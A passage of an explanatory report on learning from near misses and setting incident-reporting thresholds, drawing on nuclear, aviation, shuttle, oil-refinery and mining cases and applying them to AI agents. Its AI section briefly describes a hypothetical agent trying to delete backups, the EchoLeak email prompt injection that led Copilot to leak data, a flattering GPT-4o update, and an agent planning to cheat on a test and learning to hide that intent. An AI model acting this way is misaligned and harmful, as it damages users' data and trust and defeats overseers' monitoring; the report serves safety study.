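Finally, they work out why a controller might act that way. In a reactor, stopping emergency injection too soon is unsafe. Operators might do so because they rely on the pressuriser level to judge how much water is in the whole system, or because a light shows only the command sent to the valve. Analysts could in principle have reached Dunn's rule this way before any valve stuck. But the right scenario is easier to pick out in hindsight, and an STPA of a complicated system can produce hundreds of scenarios that someone has to rank by importance.

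Leveson's method for investigating past events is Causal Analysis based on System Theory, or CAST. Investigators draw the same kind of diagram and ask why each controller's actions made sense at the time, starting with the operators and moving up to managers, manufacturers and regulators. At Three Mile Island, they would ask why Babcock & Wilcox did not warn its customers and why the NRC paid so little attention to small leaks. The President's Commission found that the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks, although a major government study had shown that small breaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences.

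CAST therefore explains human decisions better than a fault tree does, but it gives analysts no obvious place to stop. Two teams might also draw different diagrams of the same organisation, and neither could calculate which weakness contributed most.

Leveson also proposes leading indicators that show when the assumptions behind a design no longer hold. Engineers write down each assumption that safety depends on, how they would notice if it failed, who will watch for this and what that person must do. At Babcock & Wilcox reactors, one such assumption was that relief valves would close again after opening. The Commission counted nine occasions before Three Mile Island when these valves had stuck open, and the company had not told its customers. Tracking injuries or damaged cores would have given no warning, because there had been none. However, these indicators only work for assumptions that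 somebody has thought to write down.

### Why people discount near misses

Even a well-understood near miss may not lead to a rule, because people can treat it as proof that the system is safe. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. In the first of two sets of experiments, students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions ended in a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed clearly from the rating after a failure.

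In the second set, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses affected people's own choices. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm might damage it. All of them got data on how likely the rover was to fail, but only some also read about a near miss. Those who did felt safer and were more willing to take the risk, even though the stated risk was the same.

Feeling safer after a harmless event is sometimes reasonable. As in the Bayesian estimates of generator failures, each success under similar conditions is some evidence that the risk is lower. But Davis-Besse was at 9% power, so its survival is weak evidence that a reactor at full power would survive. In the rover experiment, participants already had the failure data, so their greater confidence is harder to defend as learning. The experiments do not show how strong the effect is among people who would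 lose their jobs or their lives if they were wrong.

The way people describe a near miss can change its effect. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people take more risks if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and become more willing to take precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. They found this in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water drilling. An investigator could describe Davis-Besse as a stuck valve that somebody closed within 20 minutes, or as operators turning down the emergency cooling while the reactor was losing water. Both descriptions are accurate, but readers are more likely to act on the second.

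Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, looked for the same problem outside the laboratory, using records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. An airline's safety improved after its own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses with obvious dangers. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) gives fires on board and ice on the wings as examples of these dangers, both of which had caused accidents before. Safety did not improve after near misses that looked harmless, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary.

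A more charitable explanation for this result is that near misses that look harmless may really be less dangerous, so airlines have less to gain from studying them. Accidents are also so rare that a small improvement would be hard to detect. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that Madsen thought airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world. The result is still discouraging for AI developers, because if organisations learn mainly from near misses that resemble past accidents, an industry with few past accidents will find it hard to recognise which near misses matter.

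Organisations can also get used to a recurring warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. From 1981, engineers found damaged rings after some flights. They analysed the damage, concluded that enough safety margin remained and accepted it as a normal risk. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted.

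On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather might stop the O-rings from sealing. NASA officials challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. In Vaughan's account, the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules and documented their reasoning. More discipline would not have helped much, because the accepted standard had shifted.

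NASA repeated the pattern with the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. The design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam came off on most flights, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and NASA launched another shuttle the following month. In January 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in the wing of the shuttle Columbia. The shuttle broke apart on its return, and all seven people on board died. The kind of indicator Leveson proposes would have shown on many flights that a design assumption had failed.

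Bagian, a former astronaut, warns against judging such decisions by their outcomes, because a reasonable decision can end badly. In any large project, people raise doubts at the last minute, sometimes to protect themselves from blame, and a manager has to ask what data support those doubts. This is a fair defence of some choices made the night before a launch. It is weaker for NASA's earlier handling of the problems, because NASA had years of damaged rings and fallen foam to examine with no countdown under way.

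Bagian's department provides some evidence that organisations can take near misses more seriously. Under its old reporting system, near misses made up 0.05% of reports, and fewer than half of its in-depth analyses led to any action. Under a new system that emphasised near misses, they made up 95% of reports, and more than 99% of analyses led to action. The department also promised not to use these analyses to punish anyone, and sent crimes and intentionally unsafe acts to a separate process. Reporting then rose thirtyfold, although Bagian could not prove that the new rules caused the rise. The figures do not measure how much harm these actions prevented, and Bagian acknowledges that some were ineffective.

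The department found enough problems to issue 100 national alerts a day, but it issued only three or four a month so that people wouldn't ignore them.

### Investigating an AI agent

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to investigate events like the imaginary hospital agent's blocked attempt to delete backups. They divide the possible causes into three groups:

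- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task. The hospital's request may have been vague, or the agent may have had more access than it needed.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in how the agent noticed information, interpreted it, chose an action or carried it out. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that a model thinks as people do.

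To choose between these explanations, investigators need the user's request, everything the agent read, its commands and their results, and its reasoning trace, the text that many models write while working through a problem. They also need the exact versions of the model and scaffolding, a list of recent changes, and what each tool allowed the agent to do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds records of the organisation's own decisions, such as who approved a change and what risks they assumed. Without those records, investigators could explain what the agent did but not why its developer had left the backups exposed.

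Developers may delete the evidence of a near miss before anyone realises it matters. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also let some customers opt out of storage. Such limits protect privacy, but 30 days may be too short. Dunn wrote the memo about Davis-Besse more than four months after the valve stuck. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, even if nobody has reported a problem.

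Automatic monitoring does not catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for detecting near misses in AI.

Outsiders usually have much less information than the developer. In 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether Copilot failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and followed the attacker's anyway. Training a model to make that distinction would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

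Even a developer with all the logs may not find what inside the model caused a near miss. Engineers can take a relief valve apart, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, which nobody chose individually. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had full access to the model and its training, yet could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

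Reasoning traces are useful but unreliable evidence. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose trace revealed a plan to cheat on a programming test. But a trace does not always match the process that produced a model's answer. Researchers at OpenAI found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

AI investigators have one advantage over nuclear engineers, who could not repeat the Davis-Besse event at full power to see what happened. If the developer has kept the right version of the model and its environment, investigators can run the same task hundreds of times, changing one detail each time. They might learn that an agent tries to delete backups only when the request mentions a deadline. This would identify a trigger, but not explain why the model responds to deadlines that way or what else might provoke the same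 behaviour.

Staff may also get used to blocked actions. If a permission check stops 50 deletions a week, a busy team may conclude that the check works and stop reading the reports. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that organisations often absorb AI failures into their routines before they recognise them as hazards. They do not measure this, but their argument fits what happened with the shuttle's foam.

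Developers can still write useful rules without understanding how a model works internally. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a model only propose actions and that separate software decide whether to authorise them, with a human or an independent check for the most dangerous ones. Such a rule could stop an agent from deleting backups whatever its reason, much as Dunn's rule would have protected a reactor whatever had caused the leak. But developers have to decide how broad the rule should be. If they restrict only deletion, an agent might destroy the same records by overwriting them. Without knowing why the agent tried to delete the records, developers cannot be sure which other actions to restrict.

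## Which events should be reported?

An organisation cannot learn from a near miss that nobody reports, but if staff report everything, the important events may go unread. The reporting threshold determines which events people must or may report. If it is too high, dangerous events never come to the attention of anyone who could act. If it is too low, people spend time on false alarms, which are events that posed little danger. The National Academy of Engineering warns that false alarms are a particular problem when every report requires a thorough analysis or a repair. They can also convince people that the reporting system has little value.

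A badly worded threshold can also leave events unreported. The Academy describes staff at chemical companies who noticed precursors but did not report them because they did not fit the official definition, even though their managers would have wanted to know.

Vague wording lets companies interpret reporting rules in their own favour. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes how car manufacturers exploited unclear American rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. One manufacturer denied that a problem affected safety and later recalled cars because of it. Precise wording can also leave a loophole. Some American states did not require companies to report a theft of encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer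 complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### When is a report worth its cost?

In principle, an event is worth reporting if:

conditional accident probability × loss from the accident × chance that the report prevents it > cost of handling the report

Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, a report has a 10% chance of preventing it, and each report costs $5,000 to handle. The threshold is then:

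$5,000 ÷ ($10 billion × 0.1) = 0.000005, or 5 in a million

Suppose that reporting an event costs $5,000 and that the report's value is proportional to the chance of the event leading to an accident. If reporting an event with a one in 10,000 chance is worth $100,000, or 20 times the cost, then reporting one with a one in 10 million chance would be worth only $100. A report would be worth its cost if the chance were at least one in 200,000. This threshold is close to the one in a million that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to define a nuclear precursor, differing by a factor of five.

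The chance that a report will help prevent an accident depends on what the organisation already knows. The first report of a confusing chart might well lead someone to correct it, but the hundredth adds little unless it shows that the correction failed. A report of an unfamiliar fault can therefore be more useful than a report of a more dangerous fault that everybody understands.

If the accident is human extinction and each of 8 billion lives counts as a loss of $10 million, the total loss is $80 quadrillion and the threshold falls to about 0.6 in a trillion. Nobody can tell whether an AI agent's blocked command had a one in a billion or a one in a trillion chance of ending in extinction. Almost any event might therefore pass the test, so the rule no longer helps anyone choose which events to report.

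A more practical approach is to name categories of event that people can recognise without calculating anything, collect every event in those categories, and sort them afterwards. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 events a year. Analysing them all at $5,000 each would cost $50 million. If a quick first look costs $50 per event and staff then analyse the 200 most worrying in full, the total is $1.5 million. The first look will miss some important events, but the developer can keep the records and return to them.

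A list of categories covers only the events its authors thought of, so the Academy recommends that even strict schemes have some way to accept unexpected events that look severe. That option is especially important for general-purpose AI. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue that many of its risks depend on how people use it and may become apparent only after release. They want reports from users as well as developers.

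### Mandatory reports in nuclear power

American nuclear plants report by category. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system*, as it stood in July 2026, an operator has 60 days after discovering an event to send the NRC a written report. The categories include:

- a shutdown that the plant's operating limits required
- an event that set off the emergency cooling or another listed safety system
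- a condition that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job
- a single cause that disabled two independent parts of a safety system
- a release of radioactive material above a set concentration.

Operators must report these events "regardless of the significance" of the part that started them, so they don't have to judge how close the plant came to an accident. To reduce false alarms, the rule exempts some events, such as a safety system starting as part of a planned test. For the most urgent events, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires notification within one, four or eight hours. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual*, the agency expects about 563 responses a year on its forms for telephone notifications, from all kinds of nuclear licence holders.

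The NRC uses event reports to organise emergency responses and to pass on lessons to plants. Each written report must therefore make sense to readers who know about reactors but not about that particular plant. It must describe the causes, the operator's corrective actions and any earlier similar events at the plant that the operator knows of.

It is hard to tell how much these reports have improved safety, because the NRC ordered so many other changes after Three Mile Island. Computer security provides clearer evidence that mandatory reporting can reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when states required companies to report security breaches to their attorneys general. Companies may have taken more care so that they would have no breaches to report. If so, the benefit came from deterrence, and companies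 may not have learned anything from one another's breaches.

An AI developer could write similar categories without estimating probabilities. The categories might include any attempt by an agent to delete backups or turn off its own logging, and any single fault that disabled two safeguards. The developer would probably want to handle planned tests separately, because staff provoke such behaviour on purpose during them.

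### Confidential reports in aviation

A legal duty to report works best for events that leave a record, such as a reactor shutdown. If a pilot misreads a chart and corrects the mistake, nobody else may know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that reporting schemes typically require businesses to report and let users and the public do so voluntarily. Aviation also has voluntary reporting for its own workers.

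The best-known scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began after the crash of Flight 514. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report anything they think is unsafe, including their own mistakes. The FAA pays for the system but asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised people would be reluctant to trust a scheme run by the agency that could punish them.

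People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that they were unfit for the job. They must also have sent the report within 10 days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation in the previous five years.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. They can phone the sender, but they later remove all identifying details and destroy the original. Some reports then go into a public database. If analysts see an urgent hazard, they alert whoever has the authority to fix it.

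NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, and more than 2 million from 1976 through 2023. It issued 7,436 alerts in that time, about one for every 278 reports. It has never had enough staff to study every report in depth. The National Academy of Engineering noted in 2004 that the system logged only 15% to 20% of reports. Linda Connell, who directed it for many years, told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that its funding had been flat since 1997. NASA now records at least a broad category for every report and chooses some for full analysis. In effect, the system accepts many false alarms and relies on experienced staff to sort them.

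Some reports have clearly led to changes. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. AOPA traces a more important change, the "sterile cockpit" rule, to the system's reports. The rule bars airline crews from unnecessary talk and tasks during critical parts of a flight. This is good evidence that voluntary reports can lead to safety rules, but it does not show how many accidents they prevented. The Academy's evidence for precursor programmes in general has the same limitation, because it consists largely of changes to training, procedures and equipment. The committee firmly believed that such programmes can be worth their cost, but knew of no comprehensive study that had tested this.

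The system has also been hard to copy. NASA runs a similar one for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI developers also have almost no trade unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

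Confidentiality might also be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but perhaps only five people at an AI company know about a particular near miss, so removing the reporter's name might not hide who filed the report.

### Four tiers in the oil industry

In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board later recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the United Steelworkers union jointly lead the development of a standard for measuring safety. According to a presentation by Keim, who represented API, the steelworkers and two other unions withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009. API later published the standard as *Recommended Practice 754*, which reached its third edition in 2021. It sorts events and measurements into four tiers.

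| Tier | What it covers | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with serious consequences, such as a death or at least $100,000 of fire damage | API, which publishes industry totals |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences, such as an injury that needs more than first aid or at least $2,500 of fire damage | API, which publishes industry totals |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve having to open | The company |
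| 4 | Weaknesses in daily discipline and management, such as overdue inspections | The company |

A release can be reportable even if it harms nobody. Under the American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), a leak of 500 kg of flammable gas outdoors within an hour belongs in Tier 1, and a leak of 50 kg belongs in Tier 2. The Tier 1 limit is ten times lower indoors, where gas builds up and people have fewer ways to escape. These limits are easy to apply because staff only need to know what leaked, how much and where.

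Keim told the CSB that organisations can use an indicator to compare themselves only if it is precisely defined. The first two tiers therefore have standard definitions, while each company defines its own indicators for the other two. Standard definitions make the public figures more reliable, but these cover only releases that have already happened, some of which are accidents, while earlier warnings stay inside the company. As the National Academies point out, one safeguard can fail unnoticed until a second or third fails too, so companies need to check each one.

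API says it collects the data to "drive performance improvement", but its guide contains no evidence that collecting the data has improved performance. A fall in the number of reported events would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because companies choose whether to take part and may have become safer for other reasons.

### What people leave out of their reports

Voluntary reports are not a random sample of either people or events. Immunity gives a pilot who has broken a rule a strong reason to contact NASA. A pilot who merely noticed a confusing chart has less to gain, so the system's records may overrepresent broken rules relative to problems like confusing charts.

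People also fail to report problems because they fear punishment, prosecution, publicity and lawsuits, according to the National Academy of Engineering. After an accident, lawyers can often use earlier reports to argue that an organisation knew about the danger, so some organisations prefer spoken reports to written ones. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in court.

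Removing the fear of punishment may not be enough to get people to report their own mistakes. Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004), in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, studied a Dutch chemical plant where staff trusted that they would not be punished for reporting. The plant's 200 employees and its contractors sent in about two reports a day, many of them about near misses. But van der Schaaf and Kanse examined 50 of these reports and found very few in which people described their own mistakes.

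They then asked one of the plant's five shift teams to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one of the 24 operators took part and noted 33 occasions when they had made and corrected an error. They said they would have reported only three of these to the plant's own system. If the other teams were similar, operators were correcting several unreported errors a day.

Managers and safety staff had expected that operators didn't report the errors because they were afraid, ashamed or thought the errors were trivial. None of the operators mentioned fear or shame. They said, for example, that there was nothing to learn, that the system was not meant for such events, or that they had fixed the problem themselves. Yet they judged that the errors could have had consequences as serious as those of the events people normally reported. The study was small, and some operators may have been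 too embarrassed to admit shame. Still, it suggests that a promise not to punish people must come with an explanation of why their successful recoveries matter, since a recovery can reveal both how an accident might start and what would stop it.

Automatic monitoring can fill some of these gaps. The Academy found that it often detects more events than voluntary reporting, but generally only those with clear signals that someone already knows to look for. In AI, logs can record what an agent does, but they may be less useful for detecting mistakes by the developer's staff. An engineer who turns off a safeguard by accident and restores it ten minutes later may think, like the Dutch operators, that there is nothing to report.

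### Why a rising count can be good news

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = amount of activity × events per unit of activity × share of events that people report

Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights in a year and has 200 near misses. Crews report 10% of them, so the airline receives 20 reports. The next year, it makes the same number of flights, cuts near misses to 100, and persuades crews to report 30% of them. The number of reports rises to 30, even though there were half as many near misses.

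Changes in activity can be just as misleading. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656. NASA (2021) attributes this to the pandemic, when airlines operated fewer flights. Over a longer period, reports rose from about 400 a month in the system's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. This 22-fold rise does not show an equal rise in danger, because people can now report online and the system also receives reports electronically from airlines' own programmes.

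The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Unpacking the "Black Box" of Incident Reporting* warns that more detailed data can alarm the public and cause political trouble, even as they help an agency improve. A company that expects criticism for reporting more incidents has a reason to discourage reports. If regulators or journalists rank AI developers by their number of reported near misses, the developer that reports most honestly could rank last.

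To interpret a count of events, an organisation needs to know roughly what share of them it is missing. One way to estimate this is to compare separate sources. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim describe a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. A count that covers 91% of events is much easier to interpret than one that might cover 10% or 30%.

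AI developers will face this problem whenever they improve their monitoring, because a better monitor finds more near misses even if their agents behave as before. But unlike an airline relying on its pilots' memories, developers who have kept last year's logs can run the new monitor on them and compare the two years fairly.

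## How well do minor events predict major accidents?

After a serious accident, investigators often find that something similar had happened before. Wheatley and colleagues note that every major nuclear accident had forerunners, and the crash of Flight 514 had one too. To know whether such events predict accidents, we also need to know how often they occur when no accident follows.

Suppose that a certain kind of plant has an accident in one year out of 1,000. A warning sign comes before 90% of the accidents, but it also appears in 10% of the safe years. Over 100,000 years of operation, the numbers would be:

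| | Warning sign | No warning sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years with an accident | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe years | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |

The sign appears in 10,080 years, and 90 of those have an accident. A manager who sees it therefore faces about a 0.9% chance of an accident that year, even though nine in ten accidents had this warning.

The sign is still useful, even though a manager who predicted an accident whenever it appeared would be wrong more than 99% of the time. The chance of an accident is about 0.01% in a year without the sign and roughly 80 times as high in a year with it. If an accident would cost $1 billion, the expected loss in a year with the sign is about $9 million, which would justify a lot of inspections and repairs.

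If the sign appeared in half of the safe years instead of a tenth, the chance would fall to 0.18%, less than twice the average. Accident investigations can show how many accidents had a warning, but counting the false alarms requires examining the safe years too.

Foam strikes like the one that destroyed the space shuttle Columbia were a very common warning. According to the National Academy of Engineering, foam had hit the shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with photographs. Because strikes occurred on 82% of those missions, knowing that a flight had one could raise its estimated chance of disaster by a factor of at most 1.2. NASA could not have used the strikes to predict which flight would end in disaster, but it did not need that prediction to know it had a problem to fix.

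### Heinrich's triangle

Many companies have used minor injuries as a guide to the risk of major ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance company employee who in 1931 published a book on preventing industrial accidents. Heinrich estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 events that injured nobody. Safety specialists draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

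In the 1960s Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, produced a version based on about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For every serious injury, Bird counted 10 minor injuries, 30 events that damaged property and 600 that did no harm.

Neither Heinrich's data nor Bird's are good enough to support a general law. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, explain that Heinrich analysed about 50,000 incidents, but the original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. His categories were also too loose for other researchers to repeat the work reliably. Bird's figure for harmless events came from interviews, so it depended on what workers remembered and were willing to say. Both ratios also combined data from many workplaces, and an industry-wide ratio may not apply to a particular factory.

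Even an accurate ratio would not show that preventing minor injuries prevents major ones. The triangle can guide prevention only if minor and major events share causes. For example, if a factory had 300 paper cuts for every explosion, giving everyone gloves would change the ratio but not the number of explosions.

Yorio and Moore report that studies disagree on this question. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that accidents of different severity had distinct causes, while Wright and van der Schaaf found similar causes for minor and severe events on British railways. The answer may depend on the industry and on how finely researchers divide the causes. Researchers who record "human error" will find it behind almost every event, but they will find much less overlap if they record specific causes such as "the driver passed a red signal".

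### A test in 27,446 mines

Yorio and Moore tested whether minor events at a workplace predict deaths there. American mines must report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events to a federal agency, which gives each mine a permanent number. Yorio and Moore could therefore check whether mines with more minor events in one year were more likely to have a death in the next.

The data covered 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012 and included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death during a year. That is roughly one fatal year in every 300 years of operation, added up across all the mines.

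The table gives their results as odds ratios. Since deaths were rare, an odds ratio of 1.10 means that each extra event was associated with about a 10% higher chance of a death in the following year.

| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury that led to lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
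| Injury that needed medical treatment but cost no working days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

A mine with 1,000 workers will have more minor injuries and more deaths than a mine with ten, even if both are equally careful. This could explain why every kind of event predicts deaths in the middle column, which seems to support the triangle. Once Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked and the other events, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths.

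They found a similar drop when they added up lost and restricted working days. Mines with more than 100 such days in a year had about 17 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared with mines with none. After they adjusted for hours worked, the ratio fell to 2.7, which is still useful. If a mine with no such days had a 0.3% chance of a death next year, a mine of the same size with more than 100 would have a chance of about 0.8%. An inspector with time for only one visit should choose the second mine, although there would probably be no death at either mine that year.

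Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 events with no injury have the same effect as one disabling injury. They seem to have divided 6.63 by 0.08, but odds ratios in this kind of model multiply. Raising 1.08 to the power of 25 gives about 6.8, so the correct number is roughly 25. This does not affect their main conclusion that no fixed ratio exists. The ratio changed whenever they redefined severity or changed whether they adjusted for hours worked.

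They also conclude that a mine that reduces its minor events should expect fewer deaths, although nobody can say how many fewer. Their study cannot establish this, because they compared different mines and did not test what happened when a mine improved. A badly managed mine may have more of every kind of event, and handing out better gloves may reduce its cuts without reducing its deaths.

Events with no injury predicted deaths when ordinary injuries did not. This may be because mines only have to report events without injury if they are of certain dangerous kinds, such as a roof fall, a hoist failure or a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes. About 75% of the reported events were falls of a roof or rock face, and Yorio and Moore point out that these could easily have killed someone.

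That cannot be the whole explanation. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the causes of events in the same mines. Roof falls made up 73% of no-injury events but caused only 9% of deaths. Vehicles and other powered haulage caused 29% of deaths but made up less than 0.5% of no-injury events, perhaps because mines did not have to report a truck that narrowly missed someone. Roof falls may also have predicted deaths partly because they happen in underground mines. Almost half of the mines in the study produced sand and gravel, mostly at the surface, and the statistical model did not control for mine type.

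The causes also help explain why ordinary injuries predicted deaths poorly. Handling materials caused 34% of the injuries that led to lost or restricted days, but it was not among the ten most common causes of death. A mine could therefore prevent a third of these injuries without making a death much less likely. It is harder to explain why permanently disabling injuries were the strongest predictor of deaths, since 46% of them also came from handling materials. They may partly be a sign of poor management, which could cause deaths in other ways.

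### Minor injuries that could have been fatal

Some safety managers had noticed the difference in causes long before these studies. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* interviews Taubitz, who was General Motors' global safety director in the late 1980s. Taubitz and colleagues saw that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to the sprains and strains that filled their injury reports. But senior managers believed in Heinrich's triangle, and Taubitz found this belief "a huge barrier" to persuading them.

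National figures also suggest that minor injuries and deaths can follow different trends. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that recordable injuries in American workplaces fell from 8.5 to 3.0 per 200,000 hours worked between 1993 and 2016. Deaths fell by almost a fifth, from about 6,300 in federal statistics for 1993 to 5,190 in 2016, though the 2016 figure was the highest in eight years. Comparing an injury rate with a count of deaths exaggerates the difference, because the number of people at work grew. But even after allowing for that growth, deaths fell far less than the injury rate, which dropped by 65%.

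The Campbell Institute, a workplace safety organisation, recommends redesigning the triangle and setting up separate programmes to prevent serious injuries and deaths. In these programmes, staff look for precursors specific to those outcomes and sort events by what could easily have happened as well as by what did. A shoulder strained lifting a box and a shoulder bruised by a falling hammer may both require a day off, but the hammer could have killed the worker if it had landed a few inches to the side.

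Suppose a company has 1,000 minor injuries a year, and 200 of them could easily have been fatal. It runs a campaign on lifting and handrails that halves the other 800. Its total falls by 40%, to 600, but its workers are as likely to be killed as before. If the company had tracked the potentially fatal injuries separately, it would have seen that their number hadn't changed.

This sorting is a rough version of what nuclear analysts do when they calculate a conditional accident probability. Its weakness is that people have to judge what could easily have happened, and they can imagine how almost any injury could have been fatal. A company can reduce this problem by choosing categories in advance, such as any fall from above a certain height or any vehicle that comes too close to a pedestrian, and keeping them the same from year to year.

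### Why BP's injury figures misled it

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is the best-known case of a company watching the wrong events, and it later led to the oil industry's four-tier reporting standard. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers restarting part of the refinery pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. Relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured another 180.

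Before the explosion, Texas City had a very low rate of personal injuries, although 23 people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years. In calculating the injury rate, BP gave a death the same weight as any other injury, such as a broken finger.

At the Safety Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The panel distinguished between two kinds of safety:

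- **Personal safety** concerns hazards such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time.
- **Process safety** concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and equipment failures, which can cause an explosion and kill many people at once.

BP had become fairly good at personal safety, but holding the handrail and wearing the right boots do not protect a worker from a tower with a broken level gauge. BP collected some data on process safety, but the panel thought it had not understood or accepted what the data implied. Staff also combined the figures from different refineries as they passed them up the company, so senior managers could not easily see which refinery was in trouble.

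According to the Safety Board, the federal workplace safety agency also focused on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on sites where those rates were high, and so paid less attention to sites where a rare disaster was possible.

Texas City had better precursors. In the years before the explosion, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious events, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, investigated these events.

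Even these precursors could not have predicted the date of the explosion. Since most start-ups had high liquid levels, a high level could not have shown which one would end in disaster. The Baker panel also found complacency about serious risks at all five of BP's American refineries, not just at Texas City. But even without knowing the date, BP had reason enough to replace the stack, which had no flare to burn off the vapour and had already had eight serious releases.

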